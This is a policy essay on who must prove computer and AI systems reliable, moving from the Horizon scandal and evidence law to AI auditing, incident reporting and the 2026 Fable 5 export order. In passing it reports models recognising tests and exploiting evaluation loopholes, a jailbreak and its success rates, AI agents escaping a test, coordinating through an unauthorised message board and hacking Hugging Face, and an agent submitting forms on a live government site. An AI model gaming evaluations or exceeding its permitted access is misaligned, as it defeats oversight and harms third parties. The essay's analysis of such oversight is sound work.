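Britain's Post Office relies on subpostmasters, who run branches as independent businesses. From 1999 it gave them an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, and demanded that they cover any shortfall the system showed. Many of the shortfalls did not exist. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, compared with 90 convictions in the 11 years before. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

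A change in the law had made these cases easier to win. Section 69 of a 1984 Act required anyone relying on a computer record in court to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Gazette recounts that the Post Office wanted the section repealed because prosecutions might fail on its technical requirements. Parliament's repeal took effect in 2000, and courts have since presumed that computers work correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working.

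A subpostmaster could rarely show this without access to the system, which the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for data about Horizon before her trial in 2010. The Post Office resisted, and the judge let the trial go ahead. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence for it, including at Misra's trial, had known about faults and failed to tell the courts. The barrister also recorded hearing that someone had ordered the shredding of minutes from calls about Horizon's problems. Lawyers for the convicted subpostmasters did not see this advice until 2020.

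The truth came out mostly through a civil lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters. The Post Office at first resisted handing over the error log. In December 2019 the judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more with an Act in May 2024.

People still disagree about how much the presumption contributed to the wrongful convictions. According to BCS, the British professional body for computing, the Ministry of Justice attributed them to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence. That is at least partly right, and section 69 might not have prevented the convictions. Courts had applied the section loosely, accepting a store detective's word that a shop's tills worked. Even after its repeal, Fujitsu's witnesses kept including a standard sentence that the computer had been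 "operating properly". But the presumption made withholding evidence more effective, because a defendant needed that evidence to challenge the computer.

### Reform of the presumption in 2026

The presumption was still in force in mid-2026. In February Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In March she proposed a narrower version, which would have ended the presumption but still admitted unchallenged computer evidence.

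The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, replied that about 90% of criminal cases involve computer evidence, most of it uncontroversial. She said that if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, defence lawyers would make them do it every time. Rape cases that depend on social media messages might collapse, she said, because British police can't compel foreign companies to vouch for their systems. Lord Arbuthnot, a longstanding campaigner for the subpostmasters, had pointed out earlier in the debate that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and their courts still function. Levitt said these comparisons needed more work. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) has the full exchange.

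Levitt instead offered new court rules that would require more disclosure when computer evidence could decide an issue in a case, and Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment. On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken (*1 May 2026 minutes*, 2026). The draft deals with hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system. The committee left the draft out of the rules it made in June.

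Disclosure is probably the right place to start, since it takes little work in routine cases and would have helped Misra. Lawyers and computer scientists had already suggested something similar when the ministry asked for advice. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), published by the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, treats disclosure as central to the right to a fair trial. Under that plan, anyone relying on a computer record would first hand over material such as the log of known errors, and a defendant would not have to identify a fault to get it.

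The Post Office has not entirely changed its ways. In June 2026 it was objecting to the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program (Flinders, 2026, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*).

### Rule 707

In American law, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets a reliability standard for expert witnesses, so a party could offer an AI system's analysis without an expert and argue that the standard doesn't apply. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by requiring the party to show that the output was based on sufficient data and that the system used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the facts, as Stone explains in *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence*.

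The proposal has stalled. It drew more than 70 written comments, and witnesses testified at two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the proposal, and in June its parent committee sent it back for further study. A mini-conference was due in the autumn, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that no version could take effect for more than three years.

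The Justice Department thinks that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that Rule 707 addresses a speculative problem. The American Bar Association also calls Rule 707 redundant, while the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, thinks it is too broad. If Rule 702 does cover machine output presented without a witness, a short amendment saying so would do little harm. Without one, defendants depend on each judge reading Rule 702 that way.

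### A face match in Detroit

Neither rule would stop the police from relying on a bad match before trial. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and daughters over the theft of watches from a shop in 2018. The state police had run a blurry security-camera image through facial recognition software, which listed his old driving-licence photo as a possible match. They warned in their report that the match was not grounds for an arrest. A detective then showed six photos to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked Williams.

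He spent about 30 hours in custody before his release, and prosecutors later dropped the case. In 2024 Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest people because of a face match alone, or because of a line-up that followed directly from one.

The contractor's choice added very little to the software's match, though it seemed to be a second piece of evidence. The software had picked Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing the same two faces could easily make the same mistake.

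The detective would also have needed to know how often the software was wrong and for which groups of people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested nearly 200 algorithms and found that almost all of them had error rates that differed widely between groups. Issues in Science and Technology reports that false matches were a hundred times as common for Black men from West Africa as for white men from Eastern Europe. Those tests date from 2019, and the best algorithms have improved since.

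Even a very accurate face recognition program produces many false matches when it searches a large database. If it wrongly matches one pair of faces in 100,000, a search for a thief among 10 million photos will return about 100 innocent people, whether or not the thief is in the database.

### Who has to show that an AI model is safe

AI companies are in a similar position to the Post Office. They have the logs, the test results and the list of known faults, and the people a mistake might harm have almost none of these. A company should therefore have to show that its safeguards work before anyone relies on them. Levitt's worry about cost applies much less here, because a company releases a major model a few times a year, while courts deal with computer evidence every day.

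Some companies already accept part of this burden. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In effect, these companies required evidence of safety instead of waiting for evidence of danger. But most such measures are voluntary, so a company can decide for itself that its evidence is good enough.

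Testing the models themselves has become harder. They now recognise more often that they are being tested, and they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release. Fingerprint examiners who know they are being studied may also be more careful than usual, but they can't change their behaviour nearly as much as a model can.

Evidence from ordinary use could help fill the gap, but there is very little. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw describes the world's frameworks for managing AI risks as immature, with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in evidence. A safeguard's record in use is also hard to interpret, because a month without a known attack could mean that the safeguard stopped every attacker, that nobody tried, or that someone succeeded unnoticed.

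### Letting opponents test the safeguards

Misra's lawyers needed access to Horizon because the people who vouched for it had a motive to think it worked. Outsiders have tested AI products for similar reasons and found faults. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, found an attack that took over a ChatGPT agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them.

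CAISI also tested Fable 5's safeguards, before and after Anthropic changed them in June 2026. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's opinion alone, because government testers have less to gain from a good result. But Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks CAISI tried, how many succeeded or how long the researchers had, and a judge applying Daubert would want those numbers.

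Published test results can let readers compare safeguards without showing attackers how to defeat them. In 2025, for example, CAISI reported that the most secure model it tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models.

A company should report how its safeguards perform against a persistent attacker as well as against a single request, even when they block almost every attempt. In more than 99% of cases, Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique that Amazon's researchers reported. If exactly 1% of attempts succeeded, someone who could make 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The real danger from this technique is lower, because Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker,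 and the company may notice someone who keeps trying.

If 300 test attacks all fail, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 1%, because a safeguard that lets through 1% of attacks would stop all 300 about 5% of the time. A claim that testers found nothing therefore means little unless the company also says how thoroughly they tested and what they looked for.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

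A success rate treats all failures as equal, but some jailbreaks unlock only harmless material while others unlock a whole class of attacks. The disagreement over Amazon's report, which led to a government order in June 2026, showed that companies and officials had no common way of describing the difference. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks related to hacking, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four parts:

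| What the scale measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do as much | The model produces expert-level work that could do severe harm |
| Breadth | It works for a single vulnerability | It works for many kinds of target and task |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
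| Discoverability | Finding it takes months, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

The total sets a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak stays at level 0 regardless of its other scores. Reviewers may raise the final level, for example when no fix will be available soon, but may not lower it.

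Anthropic illustrates the first measure with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would now score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

Comparing a jailbreak with what other tools can already do is a sensible way to measure harm, but it gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the tools. Anthropic defended Fable 5 after Amazon's report by showing that weaker models could find the same flaws. It had good evidence in that case, but a company could also make a jailbreak look harmless by comparing it with tools that few attackers have or know how to use. The ban on lowering the final level doesn't prevent this, because the comparison comes before that level is set.

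Discoverability can also change overnight. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret has a low score, which rises sharply once somebody posts the jailbreak online. A company that delayed a fix because of the low score could then face a critical problem with no time to solve it.

Outsiders can submit possible jailbreaks through a reporting programme, but Anthropic reviews them itself. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A published scale would be more useful in such a dispute if a third party did the scoring.

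The scale also covers only jailbreaks that somebody has found and reported. A company that discouraged outside testing could have a shorter and milder list than one that paid hundreds of people to attack its model, so the ratings should appear alongside the amount of testing behind them.

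## Inspecting AI companies independently and penalising breaches

Anthropic reviews reported jailbreaks of its own models, and OpenAI decides for itself which users are dangerous enough to report. Outside inspectors could check these decisions, but those who depend on the company may be no more reliable than its staff. Courts have faced a similar problem for centuries, because rulers and rich litigants have long wanted judges who would decide in their favour.

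### What makes a judge independent

*Secure tenure and pay* let a judge rule against powerful people and keep the job. In 1686 James II of England dismissed several judges who would not accept that he could exempt Catholic officers from the law. Of the 12 judges who then decided the question, 11 agreed with him. Parliament passed a law in 1701 to stop later monarchs from dismissing judges at will. American federal judges serve for life unless Congress removes them for misconduct, and Congress can't cut their pay. Many American states elect their judges instead, and elections seem to affect how judges rule. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon studied about 22,000 sentences from Pennsylvania in the 1990s and found that judges gave harsher sentences as their next election approached.

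*Assignment by others* stops people from picking a judge they expect to favour them. In 2021 nearly a quarter of new American patent lawsuits went to a single judge in Waco, Texas, because anyone who filed there knew he would get the case. The next year his chief judge ordered that new patent cases in Waco be randomly assigned among 12 judges.

*Recusal* means that a judge with a personal interest in a case steps aside. Judges usually decide for themselves whether to do so, which weakens the rule. A coal executive in West Virginia spent $3 million to help elect a judge to the state's highest court while the executive's company was preparing to appeal against a $50 million verdict. The judge refused to step aside, and the court overturned the verdict by three votes to two. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled that the judge should not have taken part.

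*Published reasons* let the losing side and everyone else see whether the judge applied the law, and they give an appeal court something to check.

Each of these protections suggests a question to ask about someone who audits an AI company:

1. Who pays the auditor, and can they dismiss it or cut its fee after a bad report?
2. Who chooses the auditor?
3. What else does the auditor stand to gain or lose, and who decides when that is too much?
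4. Who gets to read the findings and the reasons for them?

The third question has already come up in Britain. Matt Clifford chairs ARIA, a public body that funds research, and he planned to stay on after taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of its science committee, asks the government whether any conflict of interest is too serious for recusal to solve. Recusal works for judges because few of them have a stake in more than a handful of their cases. Much of the research ARIA funds is related to AI, so a chair who had to withdraw from every discussion of AI could hardly do the job.

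### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But the plants chose and paid them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

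The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
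- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants kept soot and dust from their boilers within the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were over it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal under the old system and roughly 5% under the new one.

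Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported readings within the legal limit less often under the new one, so the difference wasn't simply due to better auditors moving to the new system. How honestly a firm reported could depend heavily on who hired it.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a reduction of about 40 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 if the most extreme readings are capped. The reductions were in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution.

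Duflo and colleagues made the changes together, so they can't say which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that those payments had a separate effect. The changes also seem to depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would get more work even if somebody occasionally checked the readings.

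The spot-checks add a fifth question for AI auditors: whether anyone independent repeats some of their tests. This could be easier for AI than for factories, since a second team can run the same attacks on the same model, whereas a chimney's smoke changes from day to day. Other conditions in Gujarat are harder to reproduce. The state had dozens of certified audit firms that could measure sulphur dioxide in a standard way, while few organisations can test a leading AI model and they don't agree on how to do it. The regulator also took part in the study from the beginning, which 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* lists among the reasons the evidence was useful.

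### Company auditors after Enron

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid the firm $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting and other work. An auditor paid this way risks losing the other work as well as the audit if it objects to the accounts.

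Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, responsible for hiring auditors. It also created a board that inspects audit firms and can fine them. But companies still pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not do so.

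The board's inspections keep finding poor work. In 2024 it found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits it examined, down from 46% the year before. The figure for the four largest US firms was 20%. These rates probably exaggerate the problem, since inspectors mostly pick audits they expect to be difficult, and a badly supported opinion can still be correct. But somebody should still inspect the auditors, because a reader of the accounts could not have told which opinions lacked support.

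KPMG, one of the four firms, hired people from the board and obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, which let it tidy up the files in advance. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI company would have a similar advantage if it knew which tests an inspector was going to run. Many people qualified to inspect AI companies could also get well-paid jobs at those companies.

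### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding" and praised for its "tremendous self-policing".

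Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four commitments in the voluntary pact between Trump and AI companies: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The auditors are supposed to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies also promised to work to ensure that their AI does not hack into other systems.

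*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

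| Question | American company audits | Gujarat experiment | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the auditor? | The company | A central fund | The company hires it |
| Who chooses the auditor? | A committee of independent directors | Researchers, at random | The company |
| Which conflicts of interest are banned? | Most consulting for the same client | The experiment added no new ban | Not defined |
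| Who reads the findings? | Investors see the auditor's opinion | The regulator | A board committee; no date for publication |
| Who checks the auditor's work? | A board that inspects a sample of audits | Engineers who repeat 20% of readings | Nobody named |

The accord most resembles the old system in Gujarat, but it is weaker in some ways. Auditors in Gujarat needed a certificate and had a legal limit to measure against, whereas an AI company will apparently write the standards its auditor checks it against. The accord could still do some good, because it commits six competitors to letting outside auditors inspect them and mentions future laws or regulations, which could fill these gaps. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

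Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' security and AI controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the auditors' work. Her article discloses her own commercial interest. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so a rule requiring accreditation would bring it customers. She is still right about the gap, but somebody other than the established audit firms should write the qualifications, because rules written by those firms may shut out small research groups that understand the models better.

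People also distrust some evaluators because of their beliefs, not just their financial ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes extreme risks from AI seriously. Courts disqualify judges who have prejudged a case or have a stake in it, but not those who only have general opinions about crime. The same rule would suit AI evaluators, since people are unlikely to take up this work unless they have views about AI. Using several evaluators with different outlooks would help more than searching for one with no opinions.

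Government inspectors also need protection. The Commerce Department centre that tested Fable 5's safeguards is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A president who has praised the companies' self-policing may not welcome a finding that it failed, and the centre's staff have far less job security than judges.

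### Assessors who work inside the company

Outside evaluators have mostly tested AI models before release by sending them requests, as a customer would. They can learn a lot this way about what a model will do for a user, but very little about how the company itself uses the model. The agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 were being run internally by their developers, often in tests that no customer would see.

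*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends giving assessors access to a company's systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. They would examine how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models pursue the goals their developers intended. The work would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for raising urgent problems. Working inside the company also allows tighter security than sending sensitive material out.

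Anthropic pledged to do this, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the assessors are well chosen and is glad that OpenAI signed the agreements voluntarily. But he argues that they give less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord may therefore have given the company an easier promise to keep.

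Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims the company has made. This is a good way to prevent vague reports, though the company might then make only claims that are easy to support. Apollo offers a monitoring tool, so it should disclose whether any company it assesses is a customer.

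An assessor who spends months inside a company may also start to see things as its staff do. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why the examiners it kept permanently at the largest banks had missed so much. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred too much to the banks, and one supervisor told him that the deference began within three weeks of starting the job.

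This danger isn't a good reason to keep assessors out of AI companies, because outside testers would miss most of what happens inside. Rotating assessors regularly would reduce it. So would having a second team that never works at the company repeat a sample of the tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

### Britain's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI safety in its November 2026 report. Four concern information. The government has no legal power to access models, and companies don't have to get their safety claims independently verified, produce evidence of safety before release, or report incidents. Three concern the rules themselves. Britain has not defined which harms and risks are unacceptable, has too few controls on how companies train and use models internally, and has weak safeguards for irreversible releases.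 The last three apply when something has gone wrong. Britain has no power to stop a model's deployment, offers victims poor ways to get compensation, and gives whistleblowers insufficient protection.

Britain's AI Security Institute already tests leading models, and the committee calls its work invaluable. But the institute relies on voluntary cooperation and is not a regulator. This arrangement does not guarantee that companies will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act if the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

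Voluntary disclosure has produced some useful information. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live US government website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that none were processed and that Anthropic itself told the government. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing a process. However, the incident-handling practices that federal agencies published the same month are voluntary.

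Laws that require companies to report incidents can still miss serious cases. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says California officials decided the break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under the state's SB 53. That law mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

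A better threshold would include near misses. Airlines and their regulators learn a lot from planes that almost collided, and when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, its safeguards have failed even if nobody is hurt. But companies need some protection if they are to report near misses honestly. If every near miss led to a fine, they would have a reason to look for them less carefully. A regulator could instead impose little or no penalty for an incident that a company reports promptly, and a large one for an incident it hides.

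Employees are often the only people who could reveal a hidden incident. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. Ordinary American whistleblower laws would have helped him little because they protect people who report a breach of the law, and much of what worries AI researchers isn't illegal. The law should therefore also protect employees who report a practice they reasonably believe creates a serious danger to the public.

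It is also difficult to prove why somebody was fired. OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Enron's collapse led Congress to address this problem for people who report fraud at public companies. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, employees need only show that their report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. This rule would work just as well for AI companies, and it puts the burden on the company, which holds the records.

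### Why inspection needs consequences

In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution most. These plants also risked the harshest penalties, such as having their electricity cut off, because the regulator kept those for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest reports seem to have reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

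The US Constitution has forbidden unreasonable searches since 1791, but for a long time many state courts let prosecutors use evidence that police had obtained illegally. In 1957, police looking for a bombing suspect forced their way into Dollree Mapp's home in Cleveland with a paper they said was a warrant, and charged her over some obscene books. In 1961 the Supreme Court threw out her conviction and required every state to apply the exclusionary rule, which generally keeps unlawfully obtained evidence out of criminal trials. A deputy police commissioner in New York later said his officers had seldom bothered with warrants before the ruling because the courts accepted the evidence anyway.

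Excluding illegally obtained evidence lets some guilty people go free. Thomas Davies estimated in 1983 that illegal searches led to the loss of between 0.6% and 2.35% of felony arrests in California, though the share was higher for drug offences. The rule also doesn't help an innocent person whose home the police search illegally, since there is no evidence to exclude, and it can't deter officers who want to harass someone and don't care about a conviction. Courts have since made exceptions, for instance when officers reasonably relied on a warrant that turned out to be invalid.

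The rule's main advantage is that it takes away what the police hoped to gain from the breach. A regulator could do the same with AI audits by refusing to count a favourable report from an auditor who failed the independence questions, so the company would gain nothing from paying for it. Unfavourable findings should still count, because a compromised auditor may discover a dangerous fault.

Fines work differently because a company can treat them as a cost of doing business. A purely profit-seeking company will break a rule if the gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If regulators catch one breach in five, the fine has to be more than five times the gain to deter it. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so with those odds it would deter only breaches worth less than $200,000, which is almost nothing to a company that builds leading AI models.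 California is still deciding how to implement the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) expects the state's choices to affect AI governance around the world.

The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to give evaluators access. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. If the company had a one in five chance of getting caught, that fine would deter breaches worth up to €240 million.

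The EU's system is also more independent than the accord's, since the Commission chooses the experts and the company can't dismiss them. But no company has yet paid a fine under these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked other systems. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the tests from which the agents escaped. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to punish the incidents that prompted its first investigations.

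## Limiting the government's power over AI and through it

The European Commission can order a company to withdraw an AI model, under a law that was public two years before it took effect. In June 2026, the US government forced two models offline with a private letter. Governments need the power to order withdrawals because a fine next year won't stop attackers from using a model now. But officials can also use this power against a company they dislike, and a government that uses AI itself may be more dangerous than any other user.

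### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Only a few approved defenders could use Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers soon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, which he did that day. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

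Accounts of the next day differ. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, which applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its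 users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). By then Anthropic had been working with officials on a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days. He cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risks that the models would reach people who shouldn't have them (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

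### Two accounts of the danger

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Fable 5 had written a working demonstration of an attack on only one of the flaws. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the demonstration too. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion.

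The government considered the jailbreak much more serious. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre (S&P Global, 2026).

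Officials had worries beyond the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. After the government approved a list of organisations that could use Anthropic's earlier Mythos model, Anthropic added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

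The government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders can't check it. Most of the public evidence favours Anthropic. Anthropic reports that CAISI praised even the original safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. On the other hand, officials had about a day to decide, and a company that has just launched its most important product is a poor judge of whether to withdraw it. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks believed, a few days offline would have done little harm by comparison. But weak evidence can justify only a brief stop, and Lutnick set no end date.

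### An export law used as an off switch

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The letters are quick because the department doesn't have to consult the public or, Kessler said, get approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

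This law is poorly suited to AI models used over the internet. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if someone "releases" the technology. A person who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but he applied it to foreigners from every country.

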